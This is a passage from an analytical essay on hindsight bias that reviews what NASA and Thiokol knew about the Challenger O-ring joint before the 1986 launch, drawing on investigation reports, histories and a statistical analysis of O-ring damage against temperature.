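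| Chance of an urgent memo about a sound part | Expected number of sound parts with memos | Chance that a part with a memo is the fatal one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 350 | 0.26% |
| 0.1 | 70 | 1.3% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 11% |
| 0.001 | 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.0001 | 0.07 | 93% |

The memo shows that the part is more likely than not to fail only if fewer than about one in 780 sound parts has a memo like it. A memo that says only that a critical part is critical will not meet that standard, because engineers could write one about any of the 700 critical parts. A memo that reports damage to the part on several flights and asks for a halt might meet it, if few other parts have prompted anything similar. To find out, an investigator would have to count comparable memos about parts that never failed.

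However, even a 1.3% chance of disaster is a good reason to run a cheap test when a crew could die. Grounding the spacecraft over each of 71 memos would be a harder decision, since it might never fly. So a memo can be enough to show that someone should have investigated a part, even if it falls far short of showing that anyone knew the part would fail.

### Encyclopedia articles before and after a disaster

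Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so researchers can compare how people described the same thing before and after a disaster. Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2017), in *Biases in the production and reception of collective knowledge*, compared earlier and later versions of articles on many kinds of events. They found no sign of hindsight bias in most of them, but later versions of articles about disasters made the event seem more likely and more foreseeable.

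One of these was the article on the Fukushima nuclear power plant in Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami caused an accident in March 2011. The version online just before the accident did not suggest that one was coming, but the version from eight weeks later strongly suggested it. Von der Beck's dissertation, *I knew it all along* (2018), attributes the difference mainly to facts that were known before the accident but missing from the earlier version, such as the risks of that type of reactor.

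An editor can add facts of this kind while following Wikipedia's rules on reliable sources and neutral tone. Adding them is also reasonable, because readers want to know about a reactor's risks after an accident. But someone who reads only the later version could easily overestimate how much attention those risks had received beforehand.

The researchers reproduced the effect in a laboratory. They gave 176 people the same eleven short, invented news items about a dam in Spain, and told some participants that the dam had collapsed. Everyone then wrote an encyclopedia article about it, alone or with others. Three raters who did not know which writers had heard about the collapse scored how strongly each article suggested a disaster, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Articles averaged 2.49 when the writers knew about the collapse and 1.92 when they did not. The difference is modest, and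 both averages were below the scale's midpoint of 3. Writing in a group made no difference, which suggests that a committee of investigators may not correct its members' hindsight bias.

Readers then pick up some of the slant. Von der Beck asked 446 people in six countries to read either an earlier or a later version of the Fukushima article. Those who read the later version rated the accident about 1.2 points more likely on an 11-point scale and slightly more foreseeable. They did not rate it as more inevitable. Some of the increase may be ordinary learning, because the later version included accurate information about the reactor that the earlier one left out.

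### The Columbia board's attempt

In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven, because a piece of insulating foam from the external tank had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had come off the tank on earlier flights, and NASA had kept flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how the board tried to avoid hindsight by looking at the foam incidents as NASA's engineers and managers saw them when they made their decisions. The board took the same approach to the O-rings and compared the two histories.

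The board found a common pattern, which it called "normalization of deviance", Vaughan's term for the gradual process by which a group comes to accept departures from expected performance. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to hit the vehicle or hot gas to damage the O-rings. When each first happened, engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it. After that, they took further damage of the same kind as a sign that the design was behaving as predicted. The signals were also mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by several without.

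Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared launching shuttles with known problems to Russian roulette. The board rejected this well-known comparison as possible only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent and NASA's staff did not think it was. That is a fair point about what the staff believed, but the comparison also illustrates a mistake in reasoning that can be spotted without knowing about an accident. The mistake is to treat surviving the last round as evidence that the next is safe.

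Hindsight affected the board's own account. The board called the first decision to accept damage "a turning point", although nobody could have known then what it would lead to. It said that the significance of foam and O-ring damage "became clear only in retrospect", but in the next paragraph it described a large foam strike in October 2002 as "a strong signal of danger". It also wrote of "the road not taken", the kind of language Dekker warns about. Vaughan does something similar in *System Effects*, where she explains that the signals were mixed, weak or routine at the time but also writes that the history of both accidents was "littered with early warning signs". Because she worked on the board's staff, its agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation of it.

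Some of the board's criticisms hold up without hindsight. NASA never tested what would happen if foam from that part of the tank hit the front edge of a wing, although foam had come off there repeatedly. The board also looked briefly at problems that had not caused an accident. NASA had stopped launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and over cracks in a part of the shuttle's fuel-line supports, because engineers could see clearly how those faults might destroy the vehicle. NASA could therefore respond to a danger it recognised, which supports the board's view that it did not recognise the danger from foam. That ability to respond also makes the missing test harder to excuse, since a test was one way to find out whether foam could destroy the shuttle too.

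The board found no written record of growing concern about the foam like the one the booster engineers had left about the O-rings. Investigators knew what had failed when they searched the files after each accident, so hindsight does not explain why only the O-ring files contained such a record. Hindsight may still have made that record look clearer than it was.

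## What did NASA and Thiokol know about the O-rings before the last launch?

The O-ring records begin in 1977, more than eight years before the accident, and contain reasons for confidence as well as warnings. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol had known since that year that the joint opened under pressure, and since 1981 that hot gas could burn the rings. Managers at both organisations reviewed these problems repeatedly and each time decided that the shuttle could keep flying.

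### A joint that opened the wrong way

In September 1977, engineers tested the strength of a steel booster case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. They expected the pressure to tighten the joint, but the joint opened and both O-rings leaked. A Thiokol supervisor later recalled that it opened by up to 0.052 inches.

Thiokol's engineers did not take this as proof of a bad design. They had pressurised the same case and rings 20 times, and the leaks came only in the last few cycles. *The Challenger Accident*, by historians Andrew Dunar and Stephen Waring, reports that the engineers blamed the repeated pressurisation, which they thought had pushed the rings further into the gap each time until the rubber failed.

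Leon Ray at Marshall disagreed. In October 1977 he recommended redesigning the tang as the best long-term fix. His 1978 memo, which John Miller signed, added that they saw "no valid reason for not designing to accepted standards". After oil leaked past the rings in further tests, Ray and Miller wrote again in January 1979, this time warning that the joint could open far enough to lift the second ring off the metal, which would leave the first ring without a backup. George Hardy, who then managed the booster project, received a copy. Miller had addressed both memos to Glenn Eudy, but the Rogers Commission found no reply from Eudy.

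The main evidence that the joints were safe came from seven full-size motors that Thiokol fired on the ground between 1977 and early 1980. None of the joints leaked. Marshall's managers gave these firings more weight than the pressure tests. They also trusted Thiokol's judgement over that of their own staff, who knew more about liquid-fuelled rockets than solid-fuelled ones. But the firings were a less demanding test than a launch, because engineers had crawled inside the assembled motors and packed extra putty into any gaps. People could have seen at the time that this made the results less reassuring.

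In 1980 a NASA committee reviewing the shuttle before its first flight asked for full-scale firings at temperatures from 40 to 90°F and a burst test with one ring removed. NASA answered that its existing and planned tests were enough, and the committee accepted this. That November NASA listed the joint as having a backup seal, but stated in the same entry that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal if the first failed after the pressure reached 40% of its maximum.

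### Erosion, and a backup in doubt

The boosters had several kinds of joint. The field joints, which crews assembled in Florida, connected the segments of the case. One of them failed on Challenger. The nozzle joint, at the bottom, connected the case to the nozzle.

Engineers first found O-ring erosion after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. Hot gas had burned 0.053 inches into a field-joint ring that was about 0.28 inches thick. No field-joint ring recovered before the accident had deeper damage. Marshall's engineers traced the burn to a hole in the putty and expected refrigerating the putty before assembly to prevent more. They notified headquarters but did not raise the damage at the final review before the next flight or enter it in Marshall's system for tracking problems.

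After tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that Ray and Miller had been right about the second ring, and in December they reclassified the joint as having no backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so the programme needed an exemption. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it in March 1983, a week before the next launch. He later told the Commission that people had considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

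The managers who approved the change still thought the backup would usually work. Glynn Lunney, then the shuttle programme manager, said he had expected two working seals unless the parts of a joint were at unfavourable extremes of their permitted sizes. Hardy and Lawrence Mulloy, who had taken over the booster project in November 1982, believed much the same. The Commission pointed out that neither the new classification nor the exemption mentioned this qualification. Anyone who reads only those documents will wrongly conclude that the managers believed they were flying without a backup.

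A remedy for the opening joint already existed. In May 1982 NASA chose a design for a planned lighter booster that included a capture feature, a steel lip on the tang that would stop the joint from opening. Ray recalled that Marshall's engineers debated adding it to the steel boosters then in use, but decided to wait for test results from the lighter one. The first full-scale firing of the lighter booster was in October 1984.

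### The 1984 case for flying with erosion

Flight 41-B, in February 1984, had erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint. Miller wrote to Hardy that if the putty failed, both O-rings could burn. Keith Coates, another Marshall engineer, called Thiokol's plans to fix the problem "very weak". George Morefield, chief engineer of another booster contractor, told Mulloy that the joint was more likely to fail than the similar one on the Titan rocket, which had flown more than a thousand joints without a failure.

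Thiokol based its case for continuing to fly on a calculation and a laboratory test. Its engineers calculated that a jet of gas coming through the putty could burn at most 0.090 inches into a ring. In the test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), well above the pressure in a burning motor. Marshall recommended flying the next mission on that basis, and headquarters agreed.

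Mulloy told the Commission that the O-rings had a margin of about two and a half, comparing the worst damage found in a field joint, 0.053 inches, with a test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing. A Commission staff member replied that the reviews had relied on predicted damage of 0.090 inches and a test with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%, and that the 0.125 figure came later. The Commission's own report gives Mulloy some support on the date, because it describes NASA citing a test with 0.125 inches cut away when it accepted the lighter steel case first flown in April 1983. But he compared that test with the worst damage seen so far. Compared with the worst damage predicted, the margin was about 39%.

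A more serious limitation was that the calculated maximum erosion of 0.090 inches applied only to a ring that had already sealed. If a ring had not sealed, gas would flow past it, which engineers called blow-by, and burn it much faster. Thiokol had good evidence that a working seal could survive some erosion, but that evidence did not cover a ring that failed to seal.

The way engineers tested the joints also made erosion more likely. After assembling a joint, crews pumped gas into the space between the two rings to see whether the rings held. A new putty, introduced in 1983, could hold the pressure by itself and hide a faulty ring, so engineers raised the test pressure from 50 psi to 100 and then to 200. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty that could later let jets of hot gas reach the rings.

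As the test pressure rose, the share of flights with damage or leakage at a nozzle joint went from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. According to *The Challenger Accident*, nobody carried out even an elementary statistical analysis of this pattern. There were enough data for one. Among flights through 1985 whose boosters were recovered, the Rogers Commission lists nozzle-joint problems on one of the seven tested at 50 psi and six of the seven tested at 200 psi. If the underlying rate of problems had been the same in both groups, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the pressure from that of the new putty, but it would have shown that the joint was getting worse.

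Engineers understood the connection in general terms. Brian Russell of Thiokol concluded in April 1984 that the higher test pressure might be increasing erosion, and Mulloy later agreed that this had concerned him. They kept the stronger test to make sure each ring could seal, which was a reasonable aim, but they had not worked out how much extra erosion they were accepting.

In April 1984 NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, ordered a formal review of how the joints were sealed. He left the agency that spring, and Marshall and Thiokol did not deliver the full review until August 1985.

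### The warnings of 1985

Flight 51-C, the coldest launch until then, took off on 24 January 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F. Hot gas got past the first ring in two field joints, and heat reached a second ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, said that the grease between the rings was "blackened just like coal". Mulloy sent an urgent message asking for a review of every case of erosion so far.

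In February Thiokol's engineers told Marshall that cold had made blow-by more likely, but they called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". Mulloy took an 18-page analysis, which included the point about temperature, to a review at Marshall. The version that reached the final review at headquarters was one page long and left temperature out. It justified flying partly by the joint's "redundancy", which NASA had officially stopped counting on two years earlier.

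In late June Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from April's flight 51-B. The first ring had never sealed, and gas had burned 0.171 inches into it. This was nearly twice the 0.090-inch maximum that engineers had predicted and since lowered to 0.070. The second ring had held, but gas had burned 0.032 inches into it. At the headquarters review on 2 July, Marshall presented the damage without mentioning how far it exceeded the prediction.

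The engineers thought a leak test at 100 psi had been too weak to expose a faulty ring, so they raised the test pressure to 200 psi. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint on the nozzle joint and then waived it flight by flight. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later asked him whether the failed prediction for the nozzle joint should have made him doubt the one for the field joints. He replied that crews already tested the field joints at 200 psi, which would reveal a ring that could not seal. His answer covers rings that are faulty when installed, but not sound rings that move too slowly at ignition.

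Boisjoly drew the opposite conclusion at the time. On 31 July he wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, that the company had been wrong to accept flying "without fear of failure". If a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had, he wrote, it would be a "jump ball" whether the second ring held, meaning that it could go either way. He asked for a team to work on the problem immediately.

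On 19 August Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters. They reported erosion in 5 of 111 first rings in field joints and 12 of 47 in nozzle joints. They called the lack of a good second seal in the field joint "most critical", proposed a 27-month redesign, and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Dunar and Waring write that Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence saying that low temperatures made the sealing problem worse. Ten days earlier, Thiokol had sent Marshall the results of bench tests in which cold rings were slow to regain their shape.

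Thiokol had set up its team by then, but with only five full-time engineers. Robert Ebeling, who managed it, began a report on 1 October with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. He came to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, and told colleagues on the team. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems in its tracking system, although the joint was still not fixed. Russell told the Commission he had drafted the request "because I was asked to do it".

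### Three readings of the same record

The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the flaw, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. In its view, they raised the amount of damage they would accept each time they found more. The decisions of 1984 and 1985 fit that description well. But the Commission also wrote that management never recommended a redesign, which is too strong. In July 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to study new hardware and ordered 72 steel case segments with the capture feature. Managers were planning to replace the joint, but considered it safe enough to use in the meantime.

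The House Committee on Science and Technology found that engineers had recognised the problem early enough for NASA to build new joints before January 1986, and that managers had put schedule and cost ahead of safety. If a redesign took the 27 months proposed in 1985, work would have had to start by October 1983. By then the shuttle had flown eight times, and engineers had found only one eroded ring in a field joint. The burned rings of 1984 and 1985 look most alarming today, but they came too late for that schedule and could have justified only halting flights or making a temporary fix. The committee's finding therefore depends on the memos of 1977 to 1979 and the reclassification of 1982. The finding is defensible because a remedy was available from May 1982, but it is less obvious than it seems to someone who has also seen the later evidence.

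The committee acknowledged that Congress, the administration and the committee itself had helped create the pressure to fly more often. It also found that NASA circulated so much information, with so little indication of what was important, that people had trouble "separating the wheat from the chaff". This second finding partly supports those who say that the warnings were harder to pick out at the time than they seem in hindsight.

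The revisionist reading comes from Dunar and Waring and from Diane Vaughan. Dunar and Waring accept that Marshall's managers sincerely thought the joint was safe, but write that this certainty "rested on weak engineering analysis". They disagree with the Commission mainly about whether managers hid or ignored a danger they recognised. Their judgement of the engineering is close to the House committee's.

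In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes choosing Challenger as an example of misconduct, in which an organisation broke its own rules. More than a year into the work, she found that several supposed violations had followed NASA's procedures. She then studied the decisions in the order they were made, using a collection of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interview transcripts. She concluded that the accident resulted "from mistake, not misconduct".

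### How Vaughan explains the decisions

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan found that NASA and Thiokol repeated five steps: engineers saw a sign of possible danger, someone officially acknowledged the increased risk, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. In 1984, for example, engineers found the erosion on 41-B, Thiokol filed a problem report, its engineers produced the 0.090 and 0.095 figures, managers accepted the erosion in the reviews, and 41-C flew in April. This pattern, repeated flight after flight, was the normalization of deviance that the Columbia board later also saw in the foam decisions.

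The evidence was easy to discount. Some of it was mixed, because after erosion on three flights in 1984, the next two came back with undamaged joints. Some was weak because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur, as when Thiokol attributed the damage on 51-C to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the damage became routine, and in November 1985 Mulloy told headquarters that blow-by in two field joints was "within previously accepted experience".

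Vaughan's strongest evidence is that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared the charts that justified earlier flights. The charts predate the accident, so hindsight cannot have altered them. They rule out the simple story that engineers kept demanding a halt and managers kept refusing.

She adds two explanations for why the pattern continued. One is the "culture of production", her name for a set of assumptions that treated compromise between safety, cost and schedule as normal. These assumptions were common in engineering, and NASA's tight budgets reinforced them. A booster manager told her in 1992 that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a booster whose parachutes failed sank and was expensive to replace. Thiokol's contract encouraged similar priorities. Dunar and Waring report that the company could earn up to 14% of the contract's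 value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1% for its safety record. To get extra money for a redesign, Thiokol would have had to submit a request that amounted to admitting its design had failed.

The other explanation is structural secrecy: the organisation's structure hid the seriousness of the problem even though nobody was hiding it. Thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review shrank to about two pages and ten minutes at the top. The analysis of flight 51-C, for example, went from 18 pages to one. Senior officials depended on the project's engineers for their information, and safety staff had too little independence to check it.

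Structural secrecy does not explain all of the missing information, because people also left some of it out. In 1983 NASA relaxed its reporting rules so that Marshall no longer had to tell the shuttle programme office in Houston about most problems with its own hardware. Marshall still had to report launch constraints and problems with parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, but it did not report the constraint on the nozzle joint. If Dunar and Waring are right, one or more people also chose to delete the sentence about temperature. These omissions may have come from confidence in the joint and not from a wish to deceive.

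### Four corrections to the Commission

Vaughan argues that hindsight affected the Commission's choice of evidence. The Commission had only a few months, searched the documents by keyword, and requested review charts for the boosters but not for other parts of the shuttle. She says this led it to misread four expressions.

Richard Feynman was shocked to see the phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan found it on charts for other shuttle components too, and traced it to a NASA document called "The Acceptable Risk Process", written before the first flight. Under that process, once engineers had done everything possible to make a part safe, they had to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Vaughan is right that the phrase alone is not evidence of recklessness. But NASA had not done everything possible to make the O-rings safe. It had not run the full-scale tests that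 its own committee requested in 1980 or fitted the steel lip available since 1982.

Commission members misread Mulloy's waivers as meaning that he had ignored a ban on flying. Vaughan explains that a launch constraint at NASA called for an extra review, and that a waiver was a signed document recording an exception after that review. But a 1980 Marshall letter required more than a review. A problem had to remain a constraint until someone had fixed it or had good reason to conclude that it "will not occur" on the next flight. Engineers thought the 200 psi leak test met this standard, but in November 1985 gas again got past the first ring of a nozzle joint tested at that pressure. Mulloy testified that Challenger's last launch had no project signature because the tracking system wrongly listed the problem as closed.

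Vaughan says the Commission quoted Ray's 1977 report as calling the booster design "unacceptable", when he had written that "no change" to the design was unacceptable and had listed ways to improve it. But the Commission's chapter on the history of the joint quotes him correctly. The difference in meaning is also small, since an engineer who rejects leaving a design unchanged is not satisfied with it.

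Correcting that report also does not change the evidence from the later memos. Dunar and Waring write that Ray and Miller called Thiokol's design "completely unacceptable" in 1979. Ray and Miller's memo applied those words to Thiokol's position that the design was adequate, so Dunar and Waring make a mistake much like the one Vaughan attributes to the Commission. But Ray and Miller also wrote that tests had shown the second seal to be unsatisfactory and that the joint broke accepted practice for O-rings, so on any fair reading they had rejected the design.

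Vaughan's account of what happened next is better supported. Ray worked on improvements to the joint, and she reports that before the last evening he considered the boosters an acceptable risk. He and his colleagues never recommended that NASA stop flying. But Ben Powers, another Marshall engineer, said they went along because managers had turned them down "over and over", so they accepted that the design would not change and did their best with it. An engineer in that position may have been persuaded that the joint was safe, or may only have given up arguing.

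In his July 1985 memo, Boisjoly warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan says that "catastrophe" was an official severity label at NASA, and that more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category as the boosters. She argues that the word had lost its emotional force through frequent use, so NASA's managers and engineers did not see the memo as the strong warning it later seemed to be.

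Her point fits the phrase "catastrophic failure" in the 1978 memo, but it fits Boisjoly's warning poorly. He also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight and gave rough odds on whether the backup would hold, neither of which comes from a table of failure categories. Dunar and Waring also report that no Marshall official saw the alarmed memos that members of the O-ring team wrote. If so, how NASA's managers understood the word is irrelevant, because the people who read the warning and had to act on it were at Thiokol.

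### Which kinds of knowledge the record supports

Engineers at Marshall had documented the O-ring hazard by 1979, and NASA's list of critical parts had included it since 1980.

There is much less evidence that anyone expected an accident. Boisjoly came closest in July 1985, but his phrase "jump ball" described what would happen if the first ring in a field joint failed to seal, and he did not say how likely that failure was. He asked for a team rather than a halt to flights. Ebeling wanted to stop shipping motors, but the evidence for this is his testimony after the accident.

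Mulloy and Hardy at Marshall and Lund at Thiokol were informed about the erosion and the doubtful backup. Headquarters was also informed in general terms. Weeks had signed the 1983 exemption, and he was sent a memo about the burned nozzle ring three days after the inspection. Other senior people said they had not known. John Young, head of the astronaut office, referred to "the secret seal". NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said after the accident that he would have insisted on a redesign if he had known in 1982 that the joint lacked a backup. He may be right, but knowing the outcome may have influenced his judgment.

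The revisionists have the stronger argument about what people believed. Ray and Miller believed in 1979 that the design was inadequate, and by mid-1985 Boisjoly believed that it threatened a crew. But the managers who approved flights thought the erosion was a troublesome defect with a known limit. Their conduct fits this. In late 1985, for example, they postponed by several months a test firing of the booster with the improved joint while continuing to fly the old one, which is hard to understand if they thought the old joint might soon kill someone.

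The case that they should have recognised the danger is strongest for Marshall's booster managers and Thiokol's senior engineers from July 1985 onwards. They had justified flying by calculating a limit on erosion, but a ring on flight 51-B then burned to almost twice that limit because it never sealed. Their explanation covered one way this could happen. They had no comparable evidence that a ring in a field joint would always seal, and they had officially stopped relying on the backup ring behind it. This gap could be seen without knowing about the Challenger accident, and Boisjoly pointed it out at the time. Mulloy said in a 1988 interview that accepting the 51-B damage was the fatal error, if there was one.

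The case is weaker for earlier years, when people had to weigh the failed pressure tests against successful firings and flights. It is also somewhat weaker for headquarters officials, who heard in August 1985 both that the missing backup was "most critical" and that the experts considered it safe to fly. They had good reason to ask how both could be true. At most, the claim is that these people should have treated the joint as a serious danger, not that they should have expected it to fail on any particular flight. At the end of 1985, the shuttle had flown 23 times without losing a crew.

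## Could the danger have been seen on the eve of the Challenger launch?

The shuttle's 24th flight launched on 12 January 1986 and landed safely, but with erosion in another field joint. On 27 January high winds postponed the next flight, Challenger's, to 9:38 the following morning, and forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit. That evening, engineers and managers argued about whether the O-rings would seal in such cold. None of them knew the outcome, so their argument is the closest thing in the record to a judgement of the launch itself made without hindsight.

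### The teleconference

Marshall raised the subject of the cold first. At about 1 p.m. Florida time, Lawrence Wear, its manager for the booster motor, asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about it. Robert Ebeling called his engineers together in Utah, then phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior booster manager at the launch site. McDonald told him to involve Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, and said that engineers, not programme managers, should make the decision.

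After Thiokol and NASA first spoke at 5:45, Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager. Lovingood's superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions. Reinartz told the Rogers Commission that it was his decision not to take the matter to Aldrich.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Marshall and the launch site. Thirty-four people took part, according to Dixon's *The Challenger Space Shuttle Disaster*. Thiokol had faxed about a dozen charts, some handwritten.

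Roger Boisjoly presented two charts. One, unchanged from the August briefing at headquarters, explained his concern that the second ring might not seal if hot gas got through the first. It also explained why he had accepted earlier flights: the second ring could stay in contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds. On the other chart, he argued that cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease, using up that time by making the first ring seal later. By then, the joint might already have opened too far for the second ring to seal. He later compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

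Boisjoly's flight evidence came from 51-C, which launched with its O-rings at 53°F. Blow-by had blackened the grease over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around two of its joints. Someone on the call objected that flight 61-A, in October 1985, also had blow-by, with its O-rings at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that 51-C had far more. When NASA asked him to quantify the danger, he said he had no data to do so and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness".

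Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, their lowest temperature on any flight so far. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, asked Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, or, by his own account, "somewhat appalled" by some of the reasoning. He added that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

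Mulloy objected to creating a new temperature limit the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. Two bench tests at 30°F gave him some support, because a full-size ring had sealed when gas pressure rose as fast as it does in a motor. He acknowledged to the Commission that the tests had used a scaled-down device and not a real joint. The coldest full motor firing he knew of was at 40°F, with putty that crews had smoothed by hand.

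### How Thiokol changed its answer

At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol's staff talked among themselves for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer who had tested the rings, sketched the joint again on a notepad. Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot. Both men stopped when they saw they were not persuading anyone. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers agreed to recommend launching.

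Lund testified that the group had tried to prove the motor would fail, but could not. He said he realised only days afterwards that their usual task was the opposite, to show that the motor was ready.

The managers relied on two technical arguments. One was that a ring could erode three times as much as in the worst previous case and still seal. Thiokol's own results supported a factor of only about two and a half, and the argument did not address Boisjoly's fear that a cold ring would not seal in time. The other was that the second ring would hold if the first did not, although NASA had officially stopped relying on that ring in 1982. In the fax that confirmed their decision, the managers conceded that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat, but called the temperature data inconclusive.

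Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke, so Hardy, in Alabama, heard no sign that Thiokol's engineers still objected. Boisjoly later told the Commission that managers had a right to decide after hearing their engineers, and that he felt he had done all he could.

Mulloy and Reinartz had more warning, because McDonald kept arguing with them at the launch site. He said the booster was not qualified to fly below 40°F and he would not want to defend the launch before a board of inquiry. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this was absurd, because so much fuel would barely cool even if the rest of the booster froze.

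At 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that they had resolved a concern Thiokol had raised. A few hours later an ice crew measured a surface temperature of about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster, where the joint would fail. The crew did not report the reading, because NASA had no launch rule about surface temperatures.

Most of this account comes from testimony after the accident, and the witnesses disagree about how much pressure NASA applied. Boisjoly felt that NASA was making the engineers prove the launch unsafe. Hardy remembered an ordinary technical discussion, and Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. But the charts, the fax and a line in Boisjoly's notebook date from that night. The engineering site GlobalSpec quotes the line: "I sincerely hope that this launch does not result in a catastrophe." He was afraid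 of an accident, but the note does not show that he expected one.

### What the flight record could show

The Rogers Commission published two plots of O-ring damage (erosion, blow-by or excessive heating) against temperature. One covers only the seven flights with damage to a field joint, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Both the coldest and the warmest had more than one damaged ring, so the points form a rough U and show no obvious trend. The other plot adds the flights without damage, nearly all of them warm, and shows that damage was more common on colder flights.

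| O-ring temperature | Flights examined | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–69°F | 6 | 0 |
| 70–75°F | 8 | 3 |
| 76–81°F | 5 | 0 |

The seven flights with O-ring damage averaged about 64°F and the others about 72°F. Looking only at the damaged flights hides this difference, because they cannot show how often damage occurred at each temperature.

The table has 23 flights, whereas the Rogers Commission counted 24. The boosters from the fourth flight sank, so nobody could inspect them, and the Commission apparently counted that flight as undamaged. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

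(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) = 1 in 253.

With 24 flights it is 1 in 304.

Both figures exaggerate the evidence because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the data, and someone who can try every line will usually find one that makes the pattern look stronger than it is. The Commission put the line at 65°F, just above the warmest of the four cold flights with damage and just below an undamaged flight at 66°F. With a line at 70°F, 4 of the 10 flights on the cold side would have had damage, compared with 3 of the 13 on the warm side. A difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in three.

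Ranking all 23 flights by temperature avoids the need to choose a cutoff temperature. Seven flights picked at random would have an average rank at least as cold as that of the seven damaged flights about 2% of the time, which is still fairly good evidence of a cold effect. Thiokol's engineers had proposed such an effect in early 1985, after the damage to 51-C, so no one invented the idea to fit the plot.

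All four cold flights came after engineers had raised the leak-test pressure on field joints to 200 psi, so the stronger test might also explain the damage. But the pattern remains among the 15 flights tested at that pressure. Six of them had damage, including the four coldest, which had a 1-in-91 probability of happening by chance (again with the temperature cutoff chosen afterwards).

The Commission concluded that O-ring damage was almost certain below 65°F. All four launches below that temperature had damage, but four launches cannot support that much confidence, since the result is compatible with a true damage rate of about 50%. The shuttle had also returned safely from every earlier flight with O-ring damage.

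### From damage to disaster at 31°F

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the 23 flights to estimate the risk of the launch. In their introduction, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students, they asked what would have counted as proof that the launch was unsafe. They answered that any such proof had to be probabilistic.

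They used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve relating temperature to the probability of damage. Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, gives a worked version using the same kind of model. If *p* is the probability that hot gas damages the first ring in a given field joint, and *T* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the fitted curve is

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*T*.

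Each additional degree Fahrenheit lowers the odds of damage by about 11%. The curve gives each ring a 14% probability of damage at 60°F and 82% at 31°F, the temperature forecast for the launch. Across six field joints, that is about one damaged ring at 60°F and five at 31°F.

Simonoff's main estimate for 31°F is 96%, which he got by leaving out flight 61-A because it did not fit the curve. He notes that its rings had blow-by without erosion, unlike those on the other damaged flights. But people on the teleconference had cited 61-A as evidence against a temperature effect, and Boisjoly feared blow-by most. An estimate that omits the main counterexample could not have settled their argument, so 82% is the fairer figure.

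Damage to a ring is not the same as loss of the shuttle. An appendix to a 1988 review of NASA's methods, the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, shows how one might get from one to the other. The committee, which offered the calculation only as an illustration, broke the failure into steps:

1. Gas erodes the first ring. The fitted probability at 31°F was 0.95, with a 90% interval from about 0.5 to 1.
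2. Gas also gets past that ring. This had happened to 7 of 24 eroded rings, or 0.292.
3. Gas then burns the second ring. This had happened in 2 of those 7 cases, or 0.286.
4. The second ring fails. This had never happened, so the flights gave no direct estimate.

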